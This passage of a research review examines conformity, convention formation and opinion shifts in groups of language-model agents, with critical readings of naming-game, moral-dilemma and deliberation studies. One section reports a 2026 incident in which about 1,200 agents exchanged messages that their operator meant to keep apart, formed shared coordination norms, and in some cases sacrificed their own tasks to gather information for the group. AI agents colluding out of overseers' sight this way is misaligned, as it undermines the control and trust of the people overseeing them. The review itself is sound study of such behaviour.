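The GPT models had a negative estimated pull, meaning they tended to move away from the majority, whereas De Marzo and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini followed it. The studies used different models, but the prompts may also have contributed to the different results. Okawa told the agents to "update" their answers, which an agent might take as a request to change its answer, whatever its peers had chosen.

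The effect of temperature may also depend on the experiment. De Marzo and colleagues got almost the same curves at temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, whereas under Okawa's equation β would fall fivefold over that range. This may be because much of the variation in their agents' answers came from the prompt. They shuffled the list and gave the agents new random names at every step, so a model could give different answers to the same split even if it selected its words without randomness.

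Okawa found a similar pattern in a more practical task, in which ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents proposed ways to invest $10,000. At low temperatures, the agents quickly agreed on portfolios concentrated in American assets, and returns were lower than at higher temperatures. But she measured returns over only about five weeks, which is too short to show which portfolios were better. Raising the temperature is also at best a partial remedy, because some of the disagreement it produces is random.

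### Agreement without much influence

A group may also agree because its members share a preference, even if they have little influence on one another. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, separated the effect of shared preference from that of mutual influence using small open-weight models. He arranged the agents on a square grid, told each one whether its four neighbours were in a "yes" or "no" state, and asked which state it would like to be in. The prompt mentioned no topic.

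He estimated how much the agents' answers depended on their neighbours and how much on a general preference for one word. For Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest temperature, the preference had a strength of about 2.8, while each neighbour contributed about 0.35. By these estimates, an agent whose four neighbours all said "no" would still say "yes" about 94% of the time. In De Marzo and colleagues' terms, β, the pull of the majority, would be about 1.4 and the lean about 2. A majority against the preferred word could not last, because the lean would be far above the limit of 0.11 for that β.

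Llama was the most responsive of the three models. Phi-4 mini hardly reacted to its neighbours at any temperature, and Mistral 7B stayed close to unanimous even at very high temperatures. De Nobili calls this consensus by shared preference and concludes that, in such cases, agreement among many copies is no stronger evidence than one copy's answer.

The preference for "yes" is not an opinion, so the experiment can't show how these models would treat a political question. But it raises doubt about what the lean measures in experiments on opinions. An agent that chooses "renewable energy" may favour the policy, or it may partly favour the words. Describing each position in several ways would help to separate these possibilities. De Marzo and colleagues varied the introduction to the prompt but kept the names of the positions the same.

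### Larger sides and more capable sides

The agents in these simulations saw only labels. In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) had agents argue for or against proposals on five issues, including universal basic income and the death penalty, in more than 2,500 debates. After each of three turns, a neutral agent running GPT-4o chose the most persuasive debater, and the researchers counted this as support for that debater's side.

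When two debaters argued against one and all three ran the same model, the neutral agent, GPT-4o, chose a debater from the larger side about 62% of the time with the more capable models and 65% with the less capable ones. Choi and colleagues interpret this as conformity to the majority, and their statistical test shows that the number of debaters on each side made a difference. But choosing one of the three debaters at random would have favored the larger side 67% of the time. Support for the majority rose further with four or eight agents on one side, but so did the share expected from random choice, to 80% and 89%.

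The evidence that capability matters is stronger. In debates with one agent on each side, the neutral agent chose the more capable model about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When a more capable model faced two less capable ones, it still won about 62% of the time. The advantage in one-against-one debates was largest for Qwen2.5 7B, which beat the 3B version about 83% of the time. In the other three pairings, the more capable model won between 57% and 63% of the time. Choi and colleagues suggest that the smallest models argued too poorly to persuade the neutral agent.

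This preference might not be conformity, since GPT-4o might have chosen the stronger model for giving better reasons, as it was instructed to do. On a contested issue, though, a model can argue better because it is more capable, even if its position is no stronger. If two people assign their best model to opposite sides of the same question, each may find that the neutral agent agrees with them.

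The neutral agent also had its own leanings. In a separate test with short arguments from both sides, GPT-4o favoured universal basic income in 65% of cases, opposed it in 1%, and declined to choose in the rest. Choi and colleagues therefore ran each arrangement in both directions, with the larger or more capable group supporting the proposal in some runs and opposing it in others, so the leaning could not be mistaken for an effect of size or capability.

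### Whether discussion makes opinions more extreme

Group polarization is the tendency of discussion to make a group's initial view more extreme. It differs from conformity. Suppose five agents rate a policy from −5 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour) and give ratings of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3. If they all move to 2, they have converged but not polarized, because the average has not changed. If they all move to 4, the group has polarized.

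De Marzo and colleagues' simulations can't distinguish growing agreement from increasingly extreme views, because their agents could only choose between two positions. A rise in support for a policy from 60% to 99% brings the group closer to unanimity, but its supporters may be as moderate as before.

Choi and colleagues report signs of polarization in debates with eight agents on one side and one on the other. In their example, the majority first argued for balancing elite education against public schooling, and later for dismantling the inequities that elite education perpetuates. They did not measure how often this happened. They also told the debaters never to waver and to win the argument, so the stronger language may reflect those instructions rather than a change in the agents' views.

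Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, tested for polarization in a more controlled way by adding a sentence about a habit or attitude to every agent's profile and comparing the group with a matched one without it. Some of these sentences made the agents discuss more, but the group's opinions did not become more extreme. More discussion therefore does not reliably polarize language model agents, even if a striking transcript gives that impression.

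Such a group might still polarize under other conditions. Liu and colleagues ran four kinds of simulation, and in each, at least one added sentence changed the collective outcome in the predicted direction. They also found that such a change can be misleading. In a simulation of cooperation spreading between partners, some sentences altered the agents' contributions in the first period, before any agent had seen what its partners did, so the instruction itself must have caused that early change, not agents copying one another.

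### What the simulations leave out

An agent that must choose between "freedom of speech" and "regulated speech" can't propose a compromise or say that the answer depends on the case. De Marzo and colleagues discarded any reply that named neither position and kept the agent's previous one, so an agent that declined to take sides was still counted on one. With a third option, such as "undecided", some majorities might weaken before they reached the tipping point.

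The agents also gave no reasons for their opinions. This may matter less for opinions than for facts, since Cho and colleagues found that explanations made GPT-4o mini's peers more persuasive on factual questions but hardly changed their influence on opinions. Choi and colleagues' results suggest that the quality of an argument can still matter when agents debate at length. A minority that gives good arguments might therefore grow where one that only states its opinion would disappear.

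An agent that remembers its earlier position might defend it, which would help a minority resist pressure but also make an established majority harder to dislodge. If each agent kept its position half the time and otherwise followed the curve, the group would move more slowly but settle in the same places. Reasoning might also affect conformity, but the researchers turned it off or kept it to a minimum where a model's settings allowed it. On factual tasks, Soffer and colleagues found that written reasoning halved conformity.

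In De Marzo and colleagues' simulations, every agent saw all the others. Okawa found that groups reached a weaker consensus when each agent saw only some of its peers.

Finally, all 50 agents were copies of one model. When Okawa combined GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3 in groups of three, the mixed groups reached a weaker consensus than single-model groups. This may be partly because the models' different leans cancelled out. Such cancellation is less likely on many political topics, since De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of models tended to lean in the same directions. A mixed group could therefore still magnify a shared lean, but it would be harder to push to either extreme on a topic that divides the models.

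## Arbitrary choices that agents must coordinate

When agents have to name a new file format, any name will do as long as they all agree on it. Social scientists call a shared choice of this kind a convention. Discussing a contested policy is a different kind of task, because the group can do it without ever needing to agree.

When agents must coordinate on an arbitrary label, an agent that adopts its partners' label has done what the task requires, so conformity isn't an error. Any bias would appear in which label the group settles on, so researchers look for labels that groups settle on too often over many runs.

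### The naming game

Researchers study conventions with a procedure called the naming game. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which they first posted in 2024, adapted it for language models. It works as follows:

1. A program picks two agents at random from the group.
2. Each agent chooses a name from the same list without seeing the other's choice.
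3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. Each agent's memory records the two choices, the result and its score. The memory holds only the agent's last five interactions.
5. The program picks another pair, and the game continues until nearly all recent pairs have matched or time runs out.

The prompt describes a game between two players, each trying to earn as many points as possible. It doesn't mention a larger group, and agents earn nothing extra if the whole group agrees.

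If an agent expects its partner to choose M with probability p, choosing M earns an average of 100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50 points. The best choice is the name the partner is most likely to use. An agent that guesses among ten equally popular names loses an average of 35 points a round, so it has good reason to adopt a name its partners keep using. This is informational influence, except that the peers' answers are evidence about what other agents will do, not about which name is correct.

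Flint Ashery and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each group had 24 copies of one model, which chose among ten letters. Every model's groups came to use a single letter, and all except Llama 2's did so by population round 15. The team's later work defines a population round as as many pairings as the group has agents, which would mean that each agent had played about 30 times by then. Groups of 200 agents agreed about as quickly, and groups also agreed when they could choose among all 26 letters.

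### How memories create a lean

Some letters won much more often than others. With the whole alphabet available, groups consistently settled on A, but individual agents already chose A overwhelmingly on their first move. In a more revealing test, agents could choose only Q or M. Flint Ashery and colleagues sampled each model's first choice at least 5,000 times and found no significant preference in any of the four models. Yet over 40 runs, groups of every model favoured one letter.

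Llama 3.1 chose M on its first move in 50.8% of 10,000 trials. This is not significantly different from half, but it is also compatible with a true rate of almost 52%, so the model may have started with a slight preference for M. Such a preference would poorly explain the later lean towards M, because the model chose M slightly less than half the time on its second move.

An example with invented numbers shows how memories can create such a lean. Suppose 50 of 100 agents choose M and the other 50 choose Q. After random pairing, about 25 agents match on M, 25 match on Q and 50 fail to match. The agents that matched repeat their letter. Among those that failed, all 25 that chose Q switch to M, but only 20 of the 25 that chose M switch to Q, so 55 agents choose M on the next move. If they keep responding this way, M's share will be about 60% on the third move and 89% on the eleventh, although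 no agent preferred M at the start. If all 50 unsuccessful agents had switched, each mismatched pair would have swapped letters, and M's share would have stayed at 50%.

Llama 3.1 showed a similar imbalance on its third move. The table gives the probability that it chose the letter its latest partner had used.

| Result of the first two rounds | Latest partner chose M | Latest partner chose Q |
|---|---|---|
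| No match, then no match | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Match, then no match | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| No match, then match | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Match, then match | 99.9% | 98.9% |

If the model treated the letters alike, the two figures in each row would be equal. Averaged over all eight histories, the model's chance of choosing M was 56.3%. Nearly four fifths of the excess over 50% came from agents that had twice failed to match. Once M is more common, agents match on it more often, which reinforces it.

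The agents have no individual bias when their memory is empty, but these figures show that a single agent with a suitable history already favours M. An experimenter who asks only for a first answer will miss this bias.

The lean doesn't appear to require instruction tuning. Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated the test on a version of Llama 3.1 without that training, using two random strings that the model chose about equally often at first. By its second move, the model leaned strongly toward one of them.

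### Preferences that grow, appear or reverse

An agent that remembers up to five rounds of a two-word game has only 1,365 possible memories. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, gave a model each of these memories and recorded how likely it was to choose each word. They then simulated groups of agents that chose words according to these probabilities, which made it practical to study very large groups. The simulations closely matched games in which the models made every choice.

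The researchers did this for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. They used 11 pairs of words from a test of social stereotypes, such as "man" and "woman". In groups of 24, interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways, each of which occurred with both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1:

- Agents that initially favoured "Mexican" over "American" formed groups that favoured it more strongly.
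- Agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" formed groups that favoured "African".
- Agents that initially favoured "straight" over "gay" formed groups that more often settled on "gay".

A majority vote among independent agents can strengthen a preference, as in the earlier example of agents that each choose one option 60% of the time. It can't create a preference from neutral choices or systematically reverse one. Groups also only strengthen existing preferences in the standard mathematical version of the naming game, where each agent's preference stays fixed regardless of what it remembers.

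The outcome depended heavily on the model. The four models' agents had nearly identical first preferences between "her" and "his", but groups of QwQ and Phi-4 agents favoured "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 agents favoured "his". Groups of Llama 3.1 agents almost always chose the same word from a given pair, whereas groups of 24 GPT-4o agents leaned only mildly toward one word. A result from one model is therefore weak evidence of how strongly a task of this kind biases groups in general.

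These words are only labels in the game. The prompt contains no sentence about a person, so a group that settles on "African" has not expressed a view about Africans. In Okawa's task, by contrast, the words had consequences, because the agents used them to give security work to John and catering to Jane.

### Why the number of agents matters

When simulated groups of GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 59.9% of runs with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. At that size, every group that agrees picks the same word, so the share stops rising. Llama 3.1 reached this point with only two agents choosing between "short" and "tall", while QwQ did so with roughly 10,000 choosing between "Black" and "White".

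Group size can also change the direction of the bias. Individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but the preference reversed in groups of six or more.

Flint and colleagues explain these changes with an equation for extremely large groups:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term represents agents whose memory changes from k, and the double sum adds those whose memory becomes k. The group stops changing when the two balance.

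This equation leaves out chance. Since all the agents start with empty memories, a sufficiently large group can follow only one path, which usually leads to the favoured word. In a group of three, one or two lucky matches on the other word can fill most of the group's memory and decide the outcome. In groups of intermediate size, the outcome depends on whether early luck outweighs the steady effect of the agents' uneven responses.

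For some pairs of words, agreement on the less favoured word is stable. Similarly, in De Marzo and colleagues' work, a large enough majority could keep a group on a position that its model was biased against. For other pairs, the agreement is unstable, and a small disturbance can move the group towards the favoured word.

Larger groups of agents aren't always more likely to agree. Large groups of Llama 3.1 agents often failed to agree when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more", because the agents kept switching between the two words.

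Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents could briefly justify their choices. Collective bias still appeared and grew with group size, but they have not yet established whether reversals also occur.

### Who meets whom

In those simulations, any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents with the same recorded probabilities on networks where each agent could meet only its neighbours. In 42 combinations of model and word pair, every run ended in agreement, and in 40 of these the same word won most runs on every network.

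Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When 10,000 agents could all meet one another, "she" won every run against "he". When each agent had only four fixed neighbours, "he" won 95% of runs. The model and the words were the same, so the difference must have come from the pattern of meetings.

Groups took up to 12 times as long to agree in the sparsest networks. However, large Llama 3.1 groups had failed to agree on two word pairs, and networks where each agent had few neighbours allowed agreement on one of them. Repeated meetings between the same agents made their memories more alike, which helped them coordinate.

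Researchers can also measure how firmly a convention holds by adding committed agents, which always use the other name. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% in a Llama 3 group to 67% in a Llama 2 group. Replacing the favoured name took more committed agents, so this test is also a second measure of bias. The 2% and 67% figures aren't directly comparable, because the Llama 3 group had 48 agents with a memory of three rounds, while the others had 24 agents with a memory of five.

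The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention also depends on their position in the network. On the most uneven network that Passaro and colleagues tested, the median share needed was 3% when the committed agents had the most neighbours, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest neighbours. An estimate from a group in which everyone can meet may therefore overstate how stable a convention is.

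### The dispute about leaked training data

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, question whether the agents form conventions spontaneously. They first object that the program makes agreement almost inevitable. They report that its code contains the usual naming-game rule, under which two agents that choose the same name discard all their other names. This makes later matches on that name more likely, whatever the language model contributes.

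Their second objection is that the models may have learned the expected outcome from published research. To test this, they gave 14 models the rules of the game and asked each one ten times what theory it resembled, what to do after a match and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice. A smaller number, though still many, predicted how the whole game would converge. The models did not specifically identify it as the naming game.

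In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (June 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli defended their findings, arguing that the rule for discarding names is a standard part of the game and treats all names alike, so it can't explain why one name wins too often. Later simulations by Flint and colleagues support this. In their model, an agent adds each new interaction to its memory and drops the oldest, with no special rule after a match, yet groups still agree and develop biases.

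The reply to the second objection is that the models described a game between two players. When Flint Ashery and colleagues asked several models directly whether they faced one player or a population, every answer was one player. Advice to repeat the first successful choice makes sense with a single partner, but a large group following it could not agree if different pairs kept to different names. Adding the rule "copy your partner after a mismatch" would not solve the problem, because two mismatched agents that both followed it would just swap names.

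The reply also cites groups that switched to a new name under the influence of committed agents. This evidence rules out a fixed script in which the models move towards a predetermined name and ignore their partners. But the models could still be applying a familiar strategy to what they remember, since an agent that keeps meeting committed partners has good reason to adopt their name.

The results for Llama 3.1 are harder to explain away. Some of its groups abandoned an established convention for the favoured name even though they contained no committed agents. Every agent remembered only successful matches on the old name, so the advice to repeat a success should have kept the group using it.

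Barrie and Törnberg's test shows that the models can identify the situation and a sensible response to it when asked directly, so agreement alone is weak evidence that groups of language models invent conventions as people do. The test doesn't show that the models used this knowledge during the game, because a direct question may bring up knowledge that the original prompt did not.

The reply shows that knowledge of coordination games isn't enough to predict which of two equivalent names will win, since the theory gives no reason to prefer either. But the preference for one may still come from training. A model could have learned associations with particular letters or words that affect its choices only after certain histories. Flint and colleagues accept that training data probably contributes to individual preferences, but say its effect is hard to separate from the effects of later training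 and the prompt. Their simulations explain how a group turns these preferences into a convention, whatever their origin.

### Group norms in the July 2026 incident

Agents also developed shared rules outside these games during the July 2026 security incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. It reports that the agents developed coordination norms around words such as "HOLD", "VETO", "owner" and "STOP", and that some risked failing their own task to gain information for the group. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's report describes a structured protocol for sorting messages and resolving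 conflicting actions. Soffer and colleagues interpret the investigations as evidence of a shared identity and strong pressure to conform to the group's norms. Unlike the conventions in a naming game, however, these words already had useful meanings. One agent also gave hundreds of assignments to others, so the rules did not have to spread through chance meetings between equals. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and those agents were often unreliable. The incident also cannot show whether the type of task made the agents more likely to conform, because there was no matched group working on a different task.

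## Moral dilemmas and decisions about risk

When agents judge whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one patient to save five, it matters what they agree on, whereas agents that need a shared name can settle on almost any name without doing harm. Suppose three agents rate such a sacrifice 2, 3 and 4 on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). If their ratings move to 4, 5 and 6, a measure of agreement would show no change, even though the agents now accept, on average, an act that they had rejected.

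### Accepting harm for the greater good

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) looked for such shifts in six models. In the solo condition, a model read a dilemma, wrote an argument and rated how acceptable a decision was. In the group condition, two or three copies of the model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, aiming to reach a consensus, and then each wrote a private final judgement.

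The main set of dilemmas is about whether someone may break a moral rule to produce a better overall outcome. Saying yes is a utilitarian judgement. The harm is direct in personal dilemmas, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, and indirect in impersonal ones, such as flipping a switch with the same result.

Groups accepted harm more readily than single agents in the personal dilemmas, but not significantly more in the impersonal ones. In the personal dilemmas, discussion multiplied the odds that a rating reached any given point on the scale by about 1.8 (β = 0.594, e^β ≈ 1.8). For example, a model that rated a harmful act 5 or higher in 20% of cases when alone would do so in about 31% of cases after discussion. Pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly.

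The shift varied a good deal between models. The last column below applies each model's estimate to the same hypothetical 20%.

| Model | β | Factor by which the odds rise | What 20% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.65 | 5.2 | 57% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.23 | 3.4 | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | 2.2 | 36% |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.68 | 2.0 | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 1.8 | 31% |

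GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three. The model was the least utilitarian when alone, with an average rating of 2.66 on the personal dilemmas. QwQ had the highest average, 3.56, which is still below the neutral point of 4.

The comparison has no control in which an agent reconsiders each dilemma without peers. A solo agent judged each dilemma once, while an agent in a group first wrote about it for six rounds, so some of the shift may have come from reconsidering the dilemma rather than from the other agents' influence.

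The direction of the shift also depended on the dilemma. On a separate set of dilemmas about harmful actions and omissions, groups of Qwen3 and QwQ agents became more accepting of the actions, and groups of Qwen2.5 agents became less accepting of them. Groups of Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1 agents became less accepting of the omissions.

### One dilemma, round by round

Keshmirian and colleagues publish in full one discussion, about a parent in an occupied country. An enemy doctor plans to perform fatal experiments on one of the parent's two children, and the parent must choose which. If the parent refuses, the doctor will take both. Two agents rated how acceptable it would be to choose.

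| Stage | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Round 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Round 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Round 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Rounds 5 and 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Private judgement | 7 | 6 |

Agent 1 read a message that ended with a rating of 3 and moved to 4, and Agent 2 then moved to 5. Each used the other's reasons to justify going further than the other had. If the agents had only moved towards each other, their ratings would have stayed between 2 and 3. This also isn't group polarization as defined earlier, because the agents began on the "unacceptable" side of the scale and finished on the opposite side.

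The agents gave their strongest reasons in the first round, when they pointed out that the parent was acting under coercion and could save one child. Agent 2 added in the second round that the choice might be an act of "moral resilience", and in the fourth that people can grow after trauma, but neither point is much of a reason to find the choice more acceptable. Most of the later messages repeat earlier ones almost word for word, and after the first round neither agent argued for a lower rating. The researchers chose this discussion as an example, so it may not be typical.

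### Outcomes, rules and impartiality

Groups of people also tend to accept more harm for the greater good. To test whether the models did so for the same reason, Keshmirian and colleagues used the CNI questionnaire, which separates attention to consequences, regard for moral norms and a general preference for inaction.

Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to reveal a patient's secret. In one version, revealing it would save several lives, and in another it would spare someone a small inconvenience. A group that has become more attentive to outcomes should approve more in the first case and less in the second. A group with less regard for rules such as confidentiality should approve more in both, and so should a group that prefers acting to doing nothing. A third version, in which the rules require the doctor to report something, can separate the last two groups. The group with less regard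 for rules should approve less of reporting, while the group that prefers acting should approve more.

Rokosz and colleagues (2025), whom Keshmirian and colleagues cite, used this method with people and found that only greater attention to outcomes explained the shift. But human groups don't always move towards the largest total benefit. In another experiment that Keshmirian and colleagues cite, people who had discussed how to divide limited resources favoured the least well-off.

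Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that the models shifted for different reasons, with some becoming less sensitive to norms and others more impartial. Their evidence for this contrast comes from individual models. GPT-4.1 groups became more accepting only when the best outcome required breaking a norm. Qwen3 groups were more willing to break norms in general. Llama 3.3 groups became more accepting of norm-breaking that led to good outcomes, but also of some decisions with the worst outcomes. QwQ groups favoured the best outcome whether or not it broke a norm, which is closer to the human pattern. With all six models combined, the only significant increase was for actions that produced the best outcome and respected the norm. The researchers acknowledge that this resembles the human result.

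The evidence on impartiality is harder to interpret. It comes from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which measures impartial concern for everyone's welfare, including strangers', separately from willingness to harm some people to benefit others. The paper reports that impartial concern rose in groups. But when it compares groups with single agents, five of the six models have negative estimates for impartial concern and five have positive estimates for willingness to harm. If a positive estimate means a higher score in the group, most models became less impartial and more tolerant of harm. The paper doesn't explain the signs, so it is safer to conclude that the models differed from one another than that they became more impartial.

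### When a shift is an error

If a single agent rates the parent's choice 2 and a group rates it 6, the ratings can't show whether discussion improved the judgement or made it worse. Choosing saves a child who would otherwise die and leaves nobody worse off than refusing would, so someone who judges acts by their results could say the discussion improved it, but someone who thinks a parent must never hand over a child would say the discussion made it worse.

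It still helps to check whether a new argument explains the shift and whether the order of speakers affects it. Keshmirian and colleagues' results also matter to anyone who tests models before using them, whatever their moral views. If a hospital approves a model based on how it judges dilemmas on its own, then has three copies discuss each case, it hasn't tested the judgements of the system it is using.

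### Facts that disappear during discussion

One can also check whether the agents still mention the relevant facts by the time they agree. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, measured this in 710 personal disputes from Reddit that had divided human readers and in 1,044 contested news stories. They posed a yes-or-no question about each, such as "Is the author wrong?"

GPT-5 broke each story into short factual statements and marked as critical those that could influence the answer. Each story had about eight critical facts. The human annotators' choices matched these labels about 77% of the time, so the labels are reasonable but far from certain.

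Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned answer, yes or no, and had to mention all of its facts in its opening message. In each of three rounds, it then read other agents' messages and rewrote its view. GPT-5 recorded which facts each message contained. The agents had stated almost every fact before the discussion began, so the problem here differs from a failure to share private evidence.

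The table shows the share of critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned after three rounds, when all the agents could read one another's messages.

| Model | Personal disputes | News stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 78% | 72% |

GPT-4.1 groups lost even more of the critical facts when each agent could read from only a few others, up to about 72% on the news stories.

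Some of this loss comes from ordinary summarising. The agents had to keep their facts as far as possible, but also to write a single paragraph. Their prompt included their previous message and their peers' messages but not the original list of facts, so once a fact had dropped out of every message, no agent could recover it. GPT-4.1 also tends to be brief. When Wan and colleagues asked the three models to describe news articles, GPT-4.1 wrote 87 words on average, compared with 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini.

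Summarising can't explain most of the loss, however. When GPT-4.1 agents rewrote their messages three times without reading anyone else's, the share of critical facts they kept on the news stories fell by 19 percentage points, compared with 68 points in a full discussion. This is good evidence that interaction makes the loss worse, but it isn't evidence of conformity, because an agent that has to answer several peers in one paragraph has less room for its own facts. When the researchers told agents to be stubborn, their opinions stayed much more varied but they kept hardly any more facts, which suggests that the loss of facts and the convergence of opinions have partly separate causes.

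A group of GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen agents kept 60% of the critical facts from the news stories, compared with 36% for a group of three GPT versions. Most of this improvement may have come from replacing GPT agents with models that write at greater length, rather than from mixing models, because the three single-model groups in the table kept 56% on average.

### What a lost fact is worth

Wan and colleagues illustrate the process with a dispute about a holiday. The writer's boyfriend had let his passport expire despite several reminders, and the couple had each paid about $1,000 for a trip abroad. The writer planned to say nothing more and travel alone if he didn't renew it. In its first message, one agent cited six facts, including the date the passport expired and the couple's arguments about it, and said the writer was wrong. In its last message, the agent cited three facts and said the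 writer's choice wasn't wrong, although it would have preferred one final reminder.

The agent's retention score fell to 28.6%, but this overstates the loss. Wan and colleagues calculate the score for a single agent as follows:

Retention = facts in both the agent's original set and its new message ÷ facts in either

The agent kept two of its six facts and picked up one from its peers, which gives 2 ÷ 7, or 28.6%. Without the new fact it would have scored 2 ÷ 6, or 33.3%, so learning a fact lowers an agent's score. The reported losses for individual agents, 60.5% to 84.8% of critical facts, are therefore too high as estimates of what the agents dropped. The group figures in the table aren't inflated in this way, because the original set already contains every fact.

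It is also unclear how much the missing facts mattered. The passport's expiry date has little bearing on whether the author treated the boyfriend fairly. The reminders matter more, but the agent still mentioned them at the end.

Wan and colleagues used GPT-5 to rate whether the facts that survived anywhere in the group would seriously mislead a reader about the story. By these ratings, they would do so in 31% of the personal disputes after one round and 65% after three. Wan and colleagues also had groups discuss disputes on which almost all human readers agreed and which a single model judged correctly when given the full story. The groups got 19.2% of these wrong. The lost facts may have contributed, but the agents had also started with partial information and assigned answers. A vote before the discussion would have shown how many of the errors existed at the start.

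### Conformity or a shared lean

The agents' opinions converged as facts dropped out of their discussion. Wan and colleagues found that in 59% to 76% of cases, the final majority matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly. The rate depended on the model, the stories and who could read whose messages. The researchers conclude that discussion pulls groups back towards positions the model already favoured.

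Some of these matches would occur by chance. If the model and the groups each answered "no" to 70% of the questions, independently of each other, they would still match 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The paper doesn't give this baseline. The direct answer also isn't purely a prior view, because the model read the full story before giving it. A group and a single model may agree because both found the same facts persuasive.

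If the matches do exceed chance, they point to a shared lean, because conformity alone wouldn't draw an evenly divided group towards the side its model prefers. As in the simulations of political opinion, conformity could explain why the agents end up agreeing, and the lean could explain which side they agree on. But the lean might explain both, since agents made to start with an answer their model doesn't favour could each drift back to the favoured one without any influence from the others. Wan and colleagues could test this by recording the agents' opinions when they rewrite their messages alone, but they report only the facts for that condition, so their results fit a shared lean with or without conformity.

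### A jury that hardly moved

Discussion doesn't always change judgements. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026), twelve agents play the jurors in Sidney Lumet's film *12 Angry Men*. In the film, one juror who doubts the defendant's guilt gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit.

A verdict depends on values as well as evidence, because jurors have to decide how much risk of a wrongful conviction they will accept. A juror who wants to minimise expected harm should convict only if:

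Probability of guilt > harm of convicting an innocent person ÷ (that harm + harm of acquitting a guilty one)

If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for convicting is a 10/11 probability of guilt, or about 91%. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%. Two jurors who both put the probability of guilt at 85% could therefore vote differently even if they agree about the evidence.

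Ersoz ran the jury with GPT-4o and with Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, under three conditions. In the baseline, the agents began with the film's vote of eleven to one for guilty. The second condition added an instruction to stay open-minded, and the third left out the assigned votes. The agents voted every 12 turns, and the discussion ended when they were unanimous or no vote changed in three consecutive voting rounds.

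Seventeen of the 18 juries failed to reach a verdict. The table gives the average number of times a juror changed its vote during a discussion.

| Model | Baseline | Open-minded instruction | No assigned votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |

The main result was that jurors rarely changed their votes, especially with GPT-4o, whose juries of twelve had about one vote change each. The dissenter was as resistant to changing as the majority. Twelve discussions began with eleven votes for guilty and one against, but none ended in a guilty verdict. The only verdict was an acquittal by a Llama jury whose members had not been assigned votes.

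The instructions probably caused much of this. The prompts described the dissenter as "unshakeable" in his commitment to justice and one of his opponents as "absolutely certain" of the defendant's guilt. They also listed the arguments that most of the jurors should make, even when they left out the votes. An agent that changed its mind easily would have been playing its part badly. By contrast, Keshmirian and colleagues gave their agents no characters. Their agents could also raise a rating by a single point, whereas a juror has to reverse its verdict.

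Ersoz suggests that GPT-4o was more rigid because it had received more reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of training that rewards answers people prefer. Comparing two models can't establish this, since they differ in many other ways and OpenAI hasn't published the details of GPT-4o's training. With only three discussions per condition, the differences between conditions for each model are also uncertain. The experiment shows that agents can discuss a case at length without conforming, and that the same instruction to be open-minded can change one model's behaviour but barely affect another's.

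### Risky advice from a majority, an authority or a confident peer

Some decisions about risk come closer to having a right answer. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, built 100 cases in which a user asks a question and a web search returns both safe and hazardous advice. Five agents debate what to recommend, then a separate arbiter agent reads the evidence and the debate and decides. Every case includes a safe answer, so the researchers can count a hazardous decision as an error.

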